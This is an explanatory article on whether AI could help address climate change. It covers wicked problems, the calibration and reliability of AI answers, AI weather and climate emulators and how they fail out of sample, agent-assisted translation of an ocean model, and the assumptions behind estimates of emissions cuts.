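# Whether advanced AI could help answer hard collective problems such as climate change, and how reliable its answers would need to be

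## What it would take to answer a question like climate change

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in weather, seas and ecosystems. People cause it, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide and other heat-trapping gases to the atmosphere. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so no country can protect its own climate just by cutting its own emissions. That makes climate change a *collective problem*, meaning that many actors must work together to solve it, though each may gain by leaving the work to others. Pandemics and antibiotic resistance are similar problems.

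Scientists and officials now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help address climate change. In January 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a workshop on using AI to turn climate research into decisions. Their *Accelerating Climate Progress with AI* (2026) summarises the discussion. "Could AI solve climate change?" is hard to answer because it combines at least five kinds of question, each with a different standard for a correct answer: what is happening, what will happen, what could be built, what ought to be done, and how to get many actors to do it.

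### Five questions in one

One part of the question is what is happening. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 level in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade. A right answer to this kind of question matches the world, and often someone can check it against *ground truth*, an independent fact that shows whether an answer is right or wrong. For temperature, thermometers and ocean buoys provide that fact. The human share is harder to check because no instrument measures it directly. Researchers have to separate it from natural influences such as volcanoes, and the paper gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade for the rate.

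A forecast can't be checked until the time it describes. Earth System Science Data's summary of *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) gives about four years until warming passes 1.5 °C, so anyone can check that forecast around 2030. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects that the world could warm by 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies, and is on track for 2.6 °C even with countries' pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Nobody deciding on a power station today can wait to see whether those numbers hold. The numbers also depend on policy, so if governments tighten their policies and the world warms by 2 °C, the 2.8 °C figure will not have been a mistake. Answers about the distant future therefore have to be judged by a weaker standard, such as whether they give a range that reflects the uncertainty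 and come from a method that did well on forecasts that can already be checked.

It is often easier to settle whether something could be built. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of steering the turbines in a wind farm. Each turbine leaves slower air behind it, so turning some of them slightly away from the wind can raise the output of the whole farm. The goal is clear, and a meter measures the result. An operator can try a new setting for a month and switch back if output doesn't improve.

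What ought to be done also depends on value judgements. One example is how much people should pay now to spare people in 2100 a given amount of damage. Economists usually handle this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future loss counts for less than a present one. At 1% a year, preventing $1,000 of damage in 2100 justifies spending about $480 today, while at 5% it justifies about $27. The choice of rate depends partly on expected economic growth and partly on a judgement about what one generation owes another, which measurement can't settle. An answer can still be bad if it gets the facts wrong or hides that judgement in a technical parameter, but there is no ground truth that would prove it correct.

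Answering a question like climate change also requires getting many actors to carry out the answer. Even if every government carried out its national climate plan, the world would make no more than a third of the emissions cuts it needs by 2035, according to UNEP figures in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. A right answer is an arrangement that governments join and keep, and the test is how much they emit afterwards, not how well the plan would work if everyone followed it.

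### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that social problems differ in kind from the "tame" problems of engineers and puzzle-solvers. They called social problems *wicked*, meaning tricky rather than evil, and listed ten properties they share. The properties most relevant to climate change are that wicked problems have no agreed stopping point, allow no safe trial run, and are defined in ways that depend on values.

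Unlike a chess puzzle, which ends at checkmate, climate change does not end as a problem when governments meet or miss a target. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to hold warming to 1.5 °C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP now calls a temporary breach of that limit "inevitable", so the debate is now about how far temperatures will overshoot and whether they can come back down. Sea levels would still be higher even if net emissions fell to zero.

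There is only one atmosphere, so nobody can test a carbon tax by running the century once with it and once without it. Policies also leave lasting changes, such as pipelines, cities and cleared forests, so a government that reverses a policy does not return to where it started.

How people define climate change affects which solutions they favor. Someone who sees it as a pollution problem will want a price on carbon. Someone who sees overconsumption will want people to buy and travel less, and someone who sees an injustice done by rich countries to poor ones will start with compensation. All three are looking at the same warming, but they count different facts as relevant. Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to social problems without severe qualifications.

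Critics objected that the ten properties fit nearly every policy problem. In *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems*, Auld, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) report that objection and offer a narrower test, derived from the climate case. A "super wicked" problem has four features: time is running out, no central authority is in charge, the people trying to solve the problem also cause it, and policies discount the future irrationally. Pérez-Ortiz sorts problems differently, by how well people understand the causes and how far they agree on the goal. Most people want coral reefs to recover, for example, but nobody knows exactly how a restored reef will respond to an unprecedented climate. Sorting by understanding and agreement is more useful here than the label "wicked", because it allows a very wicked problem to have some quite tame parts, such as the wind farm.

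Pandemics have much in common with climate change. Auld and colleagues find all four of their features in COVID-19. Pandemics also involve values, and *The Post-Normal Challenges of COVID-19* lists who should get a vaccine first among the questions that need moral judgement. But pandemics differ in speed and control. A health ministry has hours or days to act, while an energy ministry has years. Closing a border gives a country some protection from a virus but none from carbon dioxide. Pandemic rules also have to change quickly as evidence comes in. Early in 2020, airports screened passengers for fever, which made sense given what doctors knew of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but people without symptoms turned out to be spreading the new one. Climate policy needs fewer such reversals because the basic science is well established, but it has to stay in place for longer. The rule about trial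 runs also applies only partly to pandemics, because researchers can test a vaccine on volunteers before millions of people receive it.

Antibiotic resistance, in which bacteria evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them, is closer to climate change in tempo. Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Global action on antimicrobial resistance*, rate the two alike on the delay between cause and harm, and on being common-resource problems: everyone draws on working antibiotics, and each use makes them slightly less effective. Littmann and Simonsen, in *Antimicrobial resistance is a super wicked problem*, match resistance to all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties, but warn that solutions proposed for global warming will not simply transfer to it. The two problems differ in whether they have an end point. Resistance arises through spontaneous genetic change, so bacteria will probably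 become resistant to future drugs too, whereas Pitchforth and colleagues consider a carbon-neutral economy possible with existing technology. Cutting emissions therefore has a physical end point, even if people disagree about what would count as having done enough.

### The IPCC and three kinds of AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, already answers some of these questions for governments. The IPCC says that the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP created it in 1988 and that it now has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Volunteer experts read the published literature and write assessments, which other experts and governments then review. One working group covers the physical science, another the impacts of climate change, and a third mitigation, meaning ways to limit it. According to an IPCC factsheet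 (2021), authors use defined terms to state how certain their findings are. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 90%. Member governments have to approve the reports. Pitchforth and colleagues think that government approval helps the reports win wide acceptance but also gives them a conservative bias, since new or little-tested evidence is less likely to be included.

People propose adding several types of AI system to this work. One is the *language model*, which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. It can summarise a stack of papers on sea-level rise in minutes, but its false statements read as fluently as its true ones.

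An *AI agent* is a language model that plans and carries out many steps, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. An agent asked about heat and wheat yields might find the data, clean them, fit a statistical model and write up the result. A mistake in the cleaning can then affect the conclusion without anyone noticing.

Learned scientific models work on measurements and simulations instead of prose. In climate research, an important type is the *emulator*, a fast model trained to reproduce past observations or the output of a slower physics-based model. A physics-based climate model calculates the movement of air, water and heat step by step, which takes a lot of computing. An emulator learns the pattern linking the inputs to the results and skips most of the steps in between.

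### Accuracy, calibration and reliability

People can mean several different things when they call an AI system "reliable." *Accuracy* is the share of its answers that are right. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct.

Three hypothetical systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 90 right. System A assigns 100% confidence to every answer, and System B assigns 90%. System C assigns 99% confidence to 80 answers, of which 79 are right, and 55% to the other 20, of which 11 are right.

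| System | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with answers grouped by confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and its result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so lower is better. System A is accurate but badly calibrated, and a user has no warning of its ten errors. System B is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. System C is preferable because nine of its ten errors are among the twenty answers with lower confidence, which a person with limited time can check.

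*Reliability* is how often a system is right on a stated class of questions under stated conditions. A score of 90 out of 100 on textbook questions is little evidence of how well a system will answer questions at the edge of research, or even the same textbook questions in different words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure (which includes calibration), and limits on the harm a failure does.

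Their measure of consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy. For a task that an agent completes in a share *p* of its attempts, the score is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose two agents are each 90% accurate over 100 tasks. One always fails the same ten tasks and completes the rest, so it scores a perfect 1, and its owner can learn to give those ten to someone else. The other fails each task one time in ten, so it scores 0.64, and its owner can't tell which results to doubt. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and who or what grades the results.

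Any score that depends on right answers requires someone to know which answers were right. We can check an answer about last year's temperature, but nobody can yet check one about warming in 2100, and nobody can say which discount rate is correct.

### The cases for and against

One reason for hope is that much of the problem is factual or technical. Garfinkel, Leech and colleagues (2024), who surveyed research up to January 2023, found that AI helps most in fields with abundant data, strong theory and stable conditions, and parts of weather science and energy engineering seem to fit that description. Progress there could also make political cooperation easier, because a government gives up less by cooperating once clean power is cheap. Pérez-Ortiz rejects a strong version of this view, on which efficiency gains let economies grow without doing more environmental damage. AI may also help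 people cooperate more directly. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* describes language models that sift research for bodies like the IPCC and others that researchers have tested as mediators in group discussions. It also describes the AI Economist, a project that used simulated agents to test a learned tax policy, which did better than several established policies on total welfare and on inequality. To be useful, AI's answers would have to be better than what decision-makers use now, but they would not have to be perfect.

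Machine learning usually assumes a fixed goal, a future that resembles the past and room for harmless mistakes, and Pérez-Ortiz argues that "wicked" problems like climate change offer none of these. A gain on a narrow task can also disappear in the wider system. In research that Pérez-Ortiz cites, self-driving technology cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, but self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones over their full life, once manufacturing, infrastructure and the extra travel they encourage are included. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the concern that language models flatten public debate and so shrink the range of climate solutions people consider. Political gridlock, rather than a shortage of good answers, may be holding climate policy back. The Stockholm Resilience Centre lists uses for AI, but cautions that climate questions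 carry value judgements and inequalities that lead to gridlock, and that using AI properly does not guarantee a way out of it.

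## Predicting the climate with AI

Weather services already use AI daily to predict the weather up to two weeks ahead, and on most measures its forecasts beat those from physics-based models. Climate researchers want similar help predicting the climate in 2050 and 2100. So far they have had more success using AI to copy or speed up physics-based climate models than using it to predict the future climate from past weather.

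### How a learned weather model works

A traditional forecast runs a physics-based model from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but doesn't need the physical equations. Its developers train it on pairs of past atmospheric states a few hours apart. The model predicts the later state from the earlier one, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

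The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a learned forecasting system called AIFS, one version of which produces many forecasts at once. ECMWF trains that version for 300,000 steps on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It uses another 7,900 steps to train on more recent weather estimates of the kind AIFS starts from in daily use.

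The trained model forecasts only a few hours ahead. To reach further, it takes its own output as the next input. In *Experts* (2026), for which Carbon Brief's Ayesha Tandon interviewed ten specialists about AI in climate research, Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office describes models that reach two weeks this way with far less computing than traditional ones. At six hours a step, a two-week forecast takes 56 steps, and errors from each step carry into the next. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points. ECMWF (2025) runs 51 such forecasts, and a wide spread among them indicates that the outcome is uncertain.

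### How good the forecasts are

ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics-based system, so it can compare the two on the same days. It reports that AIFS does better on most measures, both at the surface and higher up. In its comparison of the two systems' sets of 51 forecasts, the improvement reached 25% for some variables, but AIFS was worse at temperatures very high in the atmosphere. For winter temperatures five days ahead, ECMWF (2026) finds that AIFS typically makes 10–20% fewer large errors outside the tropics, though it isn't always ahead over Europe. A May 2026 upgrade added ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF reports that AIFS beats the latest physics-based version on both.

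Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. It makes a new forecast every hour and shows temperature on a 5-kilometre grid. Brightband, which runs independent live evaluations, found it the most accurate global weather model to date, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). For rain and snow, Google reports error scores up to 50% lower than those of physics-based forecasts when measured against NASA's satellite estimates, but WeatherNext 3 was also trained on those estimates. In a separate set of comparisons, Google reports an improvement of up to 60% against the NASA data and 10% against rain gauges, so the largest figures may partly reflect how well the model has learned to match NASA's estimates.

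Average scores are also a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare events. Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva and colleagues tested three older AI models on the heat, cold and wind records of 2020, which numbered about 249,000 according to counts in Physics World. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted these records better than the AI models, although the AI models do better in ordinary conditions. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts*, Engelke attributes this to AI models being "relatively constrained" to the range of their training data. An early version of AIFS similarly underestimated the winds of Storm Éowyn in January 2025. Two days ahead, it gave a better position for the strongest winds, but ECMWF found that it put them at 33 metres per second instead of 46.

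After AIFS went into daily use, it also began to predict blobs of rain far from any weather system, which ECMWF staff nicknamed "rain pox". An upgrade to the physics-based system had changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS starts from. AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall (ECMWF, 2026), which caused no visible errors until those values changed. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight.

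### Why success at weather does not carry over

ECMWF could catch the rain pox because it could soon compare the forecasts with the actual weather and see that they were wrong. A weather service issues forecasts every day and can check each one within two weeks, so it gets hundreds of results a year, across every season. McNeall points out that AI weather models were developed under these conditions, with plenty of observations and quick, rigorous evaluation. The observations needed to check a projection for 2100 will not exist for decades.

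Besides requiring a longer wait, climate projections are harder to learn from past data. A weather forecast depends mostly on the starting state, and the training data contain many days that resemble today. A climate projection depends on how the atmosphere and ocean respond to changes such as more carbon dioxide, and it describes conditions that no instrument has recorded. William Collins, a professor of AI for climate science at the University of East Anglia, calls this the field's central challenge. He told Tandon that learned models need data and that there are no observations of the future.

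ECMWF's *AI based weather models promising future supporting climate science* reports that three AI weather models made skilful ten-day forecasts when started with atmospheric conditions from simulated climates, including a pre-industrial one and one 2.9 °C warmer. This is encouraging for weather forecasting in a warmer world, but it doesn't show that the models can predict how much the world will warm. The starting conditions already reflected the temperature of each climate, and the models only had to forecast the next ten days.

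To test that second ability, researchers need an *out-of-sample test*, which puts a model under conditions unlike those in its training data.

### What happens when the ocean warms

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Model Intercomparison Project, compared eight AI models from six groups. Each model simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. With one partial exception, the models were trained only on years up to 2014, which left the last ten years as a test.

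The AI models reproduced the historical climate well. Most came closer to ERA5's average conditions than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model, although the AI models had learned directly from ERA5 and GFDL-CM4's developers had not tuned their model to it. The AI models also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They reproduced long-term warming less consistently. Some followed the rise in temperature after 2014, but three underestimated it.

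The groups then reran their models with the whole ocean surface 2 °C warmer, then 4 °C warmer. Climate modellers have long used this test on physics-based models, and *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025) calls it a fundamental benchmark. Physics-based models clearly show the air over the sea warming by about as much as the water, and the air over land warming more. The AI models' responses fell into three categories.

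| Response to a warmer ocean | AI models |
|---|---|
| Close to the physics-based answer | NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM |
| Warming, but no extra warming over land | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen |
| Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land | ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 |

(The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

Nobody has observed an ocean that is uniformly 4 °C warmer, so the physics-based answer is only the best available standard. But the AI models disagree about whether the land warms or cools, so some of them must be wrong. Henn and colleagues looked for a simple technical cause. Several models need an ocean temperature even for places on land, and their developers had filled in a constant that stayed the same when the ocean warmed. That might have distorted their results, but it doesn't explain the pattern, because ArchesWeather used a constant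 and did not cool the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land even though it needed no filler.

In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026), a climate modeller who writes for the site RealClimate, says emulators work well in the domain their developers built them for but give "very diverse and mostly unreliable responses" to tests like the warmer ocean. "Mostly" seems fair, since five of the eight went wrong in some way. His more general explanation is that emulators learn correlations and rely on those correlations persisting, whereas a physics-based model applies physical laws to whatever conditions it simulates.

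Schmidt gives the example of persistence. The atmosphere usually changes little over a few hours, so "no change" is often a good forecast, and a model trained on past weather will learn this. If someone suddenly raises the ocean temperature, a physics-based model transfers heat from the water to the air, and the air warms. The emulator keeps the air too cool because it has learned that air temperature stays close to its previous value.

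A made-up calculation shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Suppose that every six hours, the real air's departure from its normal temperature becomes 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the ocean's departure. If the ocean stays 4 °C above normal, the air eventually warms to 4 °C above normal too. Now suppose an emulator has learned the 0.9 correctly but gives the ocean a weight of only 0.025. When the ocean is 0.3 °C above normal, the emulator's error after six hours is about 0.02 °C, too small to show up in any weather score. When the ocean stays 4 °C above normal, the emulator's air levels off at 1 °C above normal, which is 3 °C too cold.

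Better training data might help emulators learn causes. Schmidt reports results from a workshop in Seattle suggesting that they do this better when their training includes complex, nearly random changes in ocean temperature. Such changes would be unrealistic, but an emulator could no longer predict well by guessing "no change" and would have to take the ocean into account. Producing the data would require running physics-based models in ways that modellers currently don't.

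### Why the emulators don't respond to carbon dioxide

Schmidt also says that none of these emulators is a real climate model yet, because they have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Users can double the carbon dioxide in a physics-based model and see the planet warm, but most emulators give them no way to run that test.

For the AIMIP models, the immediate reason is that the organisers barred carbon dioxide as an input. They were worried about overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning a pattern that holds elsewhere. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model can use the concentration to identify the date. It can then learn that a major El Niño arrived at a particular concentration without learning anything about how the gas traps heat.

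Two versions of one emulator suggest that the worry was justified. The original ACE2 received carbon dioxide as an input and reproduced the historical warming. ACE2.1 did not receive it and failed to learn the trend from ocean temperatures. Those temperatures should have been enough. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points out that in a physics-based model, the air warms along with the ocean even when modellers hold carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level. So the original ACE2 may have matched the trend partly by using the carbon dioxide level as a stand-in for the date. The same paper tests masking, which hides some of the inputs during training so that the emulator can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Combined with removing the global average from the data, masking improved the emulator's results on unfamiliar climates.

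Giving the emulators carbon dioxide as an input would not be enough, because the historical record contains only one slow rise in the gas, with the ocean warming at the same time. Modellers can get around this by simulating the missing data. For *ACE2-SOM* (2024), researchers ran a physics-based model at several levels of carbon dioxide and trained an emulator on the output. The emulator performed well in climates that had settled at a new level of the gas. ACE2-SOM is therefore an exception to Schmidt's statement, but it copies its sensitivity to carbon dioxide from the physics-based model. If that model warms too much for each doubling of the gas, a faithful emulator will too.

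### Copying a physics-based model

This partly answers Collins's question about where the data will come from. McNeall sees promise in using AI to emulate or speed up existing physics-based models, so that climate risk information takes fewer resources to produce but still rests on physical understanding.

Researchers can also check an emulator of this kind against the model it copies, which Schmidt thinks explains much of its success. If an emulator predicts what happens under an emissions path that was not in its training data, they can run the slow original model on the same path and compare the results. They need to check only a sample of cases to decide how far to trust the emulator on the rest. Schmidt lists several uses that are going well, including tuning models, filling in scenarios that nobody has had time to run, and producing many more simulations of the same scenario.

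An emulator trained on past weather has no original model to be checked against. AIMIP could compare its models with GFDL-CM4, but none of them was a copy of it, so when they disagree, it is less clear which one is wrong.

Checking an emulator against the original can show that it is a good copy, but not that the original is right about the world. The check also covers only the conditions that researchers try. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes a test of an ocean emulator on a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The emulator reproduced both the changed average and the changed variability. But the researchers deliberately picked a mild test, because the ocean's average state then was fairly close to the one in the training data. They expect future warming to take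 temperature and salinity much further from that state.

### Hybrid models

Another way to keep the physics is to build it into the AI model. A *hybrid model* solves the equations for large-scale movements of air and uses a learned component for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Conventional models handle those small processes with simplified formulas, which are a major source of error.

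NeuralGCM, from Google, is the best-known hybrid. It was one of the models that responded sensibly to AIMIP's warmer ocean. DLESyM, which is a neural network throughout, also responded sensibly, so the built-in equations may not have made the difference.

Progress has been slower than Schmidt expected, and most hybrids are still experiments. Most climate models are written in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, while AI developers work mainly in Python, and connecting the two is difficult. The learned components also crash the simulation or produce nonsense more often than the formulas they replace. A component that fails once in 10,000 steps is a bigger problem for a climate simulation than for a weather forecast, because a century contains about 146,000 six-hour steps.

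### AI agents that translate climate models

Schmidt was most surprised that AI agents, without predicting anything themselves, can rewrite existing physics-based models to run on modern hardware. Many of these models run only on ordinary processors, while the newest supercomputers get most of their power from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI. Some research groups have spent years and millions of dollars translating their models by hand, but most groups couldn't afford to.

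In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (August 2026), Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models to translate FESOM2, a full model of the global ocean and its sea ice, from Fortran into JAX, a Python framework for GPUs. At a coarse resolution, the translated model can simulate about 113 years in a day on a single computer with four high-end chips. Adding more chips eventually stops making it faster because they have to keep exchanging data, while the Fortran version continues to gain from extra hardware beyond that point.

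A translated model can run smoothly and still be wrong, so Koldunov and colleagues tested theirs in stages, with about 640 tests in all. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an earlier project in which an agent, directed by experts, translated about 74,000 lines of Fortran into C. The C version saves every intermediate result, so the researchers could check the new code against it piece by piece, with each piece usually covering one physical process. They required agreement to about one part in 10¹⁵, the limit set by rounding, for calculations at single points, but only to one part in 10¹² for sums of many numbers, because the two programs add in a different order. Further tests covered several steps in a row, to catch errors in how the model passes information from one step to the next.

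The last test compared the whole translation with the original Fortran over the years 1958 to 2019. The researchers used the original because a comparison with the C version would not have revealed mistakes made in translating Fortran to C. The ocean is chaotic, so the two versions could not match day by day, and the researchers compared long-term averages. Both versions' sea surface temperatures differed from observations by an average of 0.61 °C, but from each other by only 0.004 °C.

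The long run also showed that an earlier version of the translation was slowly losing fresh water. The short tests had missed this error, whose only sign was a drift in the ocean's saltiness over decades. Each piece had passed its own test, so the researchers reasoned that the fault must be where two pieces joined. They found it by checking which of the model's budgets, such as heat or fresh water, failed to balance.

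These tests are much stronger than any available for a projection of 2100, because every piece of the code can be checked against the original program. But they can't reveal errors carried over from the original. For example, both versions simulate too much Arctic sea ice.

The translation may eventually help with errors like that. Physics-based models contain many uncertain settings, such as how strongly water mixes between layers, and modellers tune them until the results fit observations. Balaji (2026), in *The calibration deficit*, argues that tuning has not kept up with the growing complexity of climate models, and that this is why the latest generation generally reproduces past warming less accurately than the one before. Balaji proposes letting AI do the tuning and leaving projections of unfamiliar climates to the physics. The JAX version of FESOM2 suits this approach because a single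 backward pass through the program computes how a chosen result would respond to a change in a setting at every point in the ocean. With the Fortran version, modellers mostly have to change settings and rerun the model to see the effect. Koldunov and colleagues have checked that these sensitivities are correct, but are still working on using them to tune the model.

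## Cutting emissions with AI

AI could help people burn less coal, oil and gas in three ways: by running existing power grids, buildings and vehicles more efficiently, by helping engineers invent better technology, and by speeding up research in general. Analysts have estimated the emissions savings from efficiency and from a few inventions. A general speed-up of research could matter much more, but nobody has a good way to estimate its effect. Some technology leaders give this speed-up as their main reason for relying on future AI to deal with climate change.

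### Running existing systems better

An office's heating often runs for hours before anyone arrives. A learned control system can use past sensor readings to predict how fast the building warms up, and start the heating as late as possible. According to *AI and climate change*, part of the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of the energy a building uses. Better routes and driving make vehicles 5–10% more efficient, and a better fuel mix can improve the efficiency of cement production by more than 2%.

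AI helps power grids mostly by improving forecasts. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, so grid operators keep other power stations on standby, many of which burn gas. Better forecasts let operators keep fewer stations on standby. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites a DeepMind result in which AI forecasts raised the economic value of wind energy by 20%. That figure measures financial value, and the emissions saved depend on what the standby stations would have burned.

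AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Too much current overheats a line, so operators often apply a fixed, cautious limit. On a cold or windy day the line could safely carry more, and sensors combined with forecasts can show how much. The IEA estimates that if the electricity sector widely adopted existing AI applications, it could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity and save up to $110 billion a year.

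Existing AI is good enough for these uses, but they also need people and equipment. AI can spot a methane leak in a satellite image, but a crew has to repair it. The 10% saving applies only to buildings that already have a management system the AI can control. Energy companies surveyed for the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. Limited access to data is another barrier, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

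Some of the savings may also disappear through *rebound effects*, in which greater efficiency leads people to consume more. The IEA is concerned that self-driving cars will draw passengers away from public transport.

### Inventing better technology

Researchers looking for a new battery material train a model on known materials and their properties. The model can then estimate the properties of a new candidate much faster than a chemist could make it, so the chemist can start with the most promising candidates. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for example, proposed more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before, according to Stern and colleagues. Other scientists dispute how many of these structures are new or useful.

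Turning a predicted crystal into a battery takes a lot of work. Chemists have to make the material and check that it survives thousands of charges. A manufacturer then has to produce it by the tonne, build a factory and persuade carmakers to buy from it. Engineers can age a battery faster by heating it, but they still have to judge whether ten years of ordinary use would do the same damage. The IEA says new energy technologies often take decades to develop, and that only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies whose offer to customers involves AI.

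AI can help control nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that magnets have to hold it away from the reactor's walls, and the magnets need constant adjustment. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that they had trained an AI controller in a simulator and then used it to run the magnets of an experimental reactor in Lausanne. To sell fusion power, a company would still have to build a plant that generates more electricity than it uses, get it licensed, and compete on price with solar panels and batteries.

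### Speeding up research in general

AI can also help researchers in any field read papers, write code and analyse data. The translation of the ocean model FESOM2 is one example. In another, cited by Stern and colleagues, researchers used machine learning to examine about 1,500 climate policies from 41 countries and identify the ones that had cut emissions most. A government can use that result without waiting for anyone to build a factory, although it still has to get the policy passed.

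How much of research AI can take over is disputed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Low-carbon research includes both kinds of task. It is fairly easy to verify that a new molecule conducts ions well, but working out which problem in steelmaking is worth ten years of a laboratory's time is much more open-ended.

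### What the estimates assume

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. That is about 4% of the roughly 35 billion tonnes that the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs AI might bring. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that the actual effect could be marginal. Its 2026 update estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, again if barriers to adoption are removed.

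Stern and colleagues estimate a larger reduction, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from just three sectors. They count all greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more from solar and wind farms through better grid management | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Help make alternative proteins tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
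| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourage sharing, cut battery costs and find better sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues estimated how quickly people would adopt products such as plant-based meat. They rated each product on price, appeal and ease of access, on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. They used the history of similar technologies to match each combination of ratings to a market share. They then judged how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and found the market share that matched the improved ratings. The estimates therefore depend heavily on judgements about what AI will achieve, such as whether it will find proteins that taste better.

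More than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes at the high end of the range comes from alternative proteins. The high estimate assumes that they reach 27–50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI, and that they cost no more than the meat and dairy products they replace.

The power estimate also looks optimistic. Sun and wind determine most of what a solar or wind farm can produce. If AI helped only by letting grids accept power they now turn away, then for a 20% gain, grids would have to be turning away a sixth of all solar and wind power, and AI would have to recover all of it.

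Stern and colleagues say AI could close 36% of the gap between emissions in three sectors and an ambitious path for 2035, which is much less than a 36% cut in emissions. They left out rebound effects, and their underlying data are not openly available. They may also have underestimated AI's potential, since they covered only these three sectors and considered only AI in its current form.

The two estimates mostly cover different sectors. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes comes from industry, transport and buildings, while nearly all of Stern and colleagues' savings are in power and food. The totals can therefore differ without either being wrong, but adding them would count some road transport savings twice.

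### What data centres add

Training and running AI in data centres also uses electricity. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA, in its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level, and their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70%. These figures imply that emissions per unit of electricity will fall by about 15%. How clean the electricity is depends on the country. By 2030, natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewables will meet about 70% of data centres' needs in the European Union.

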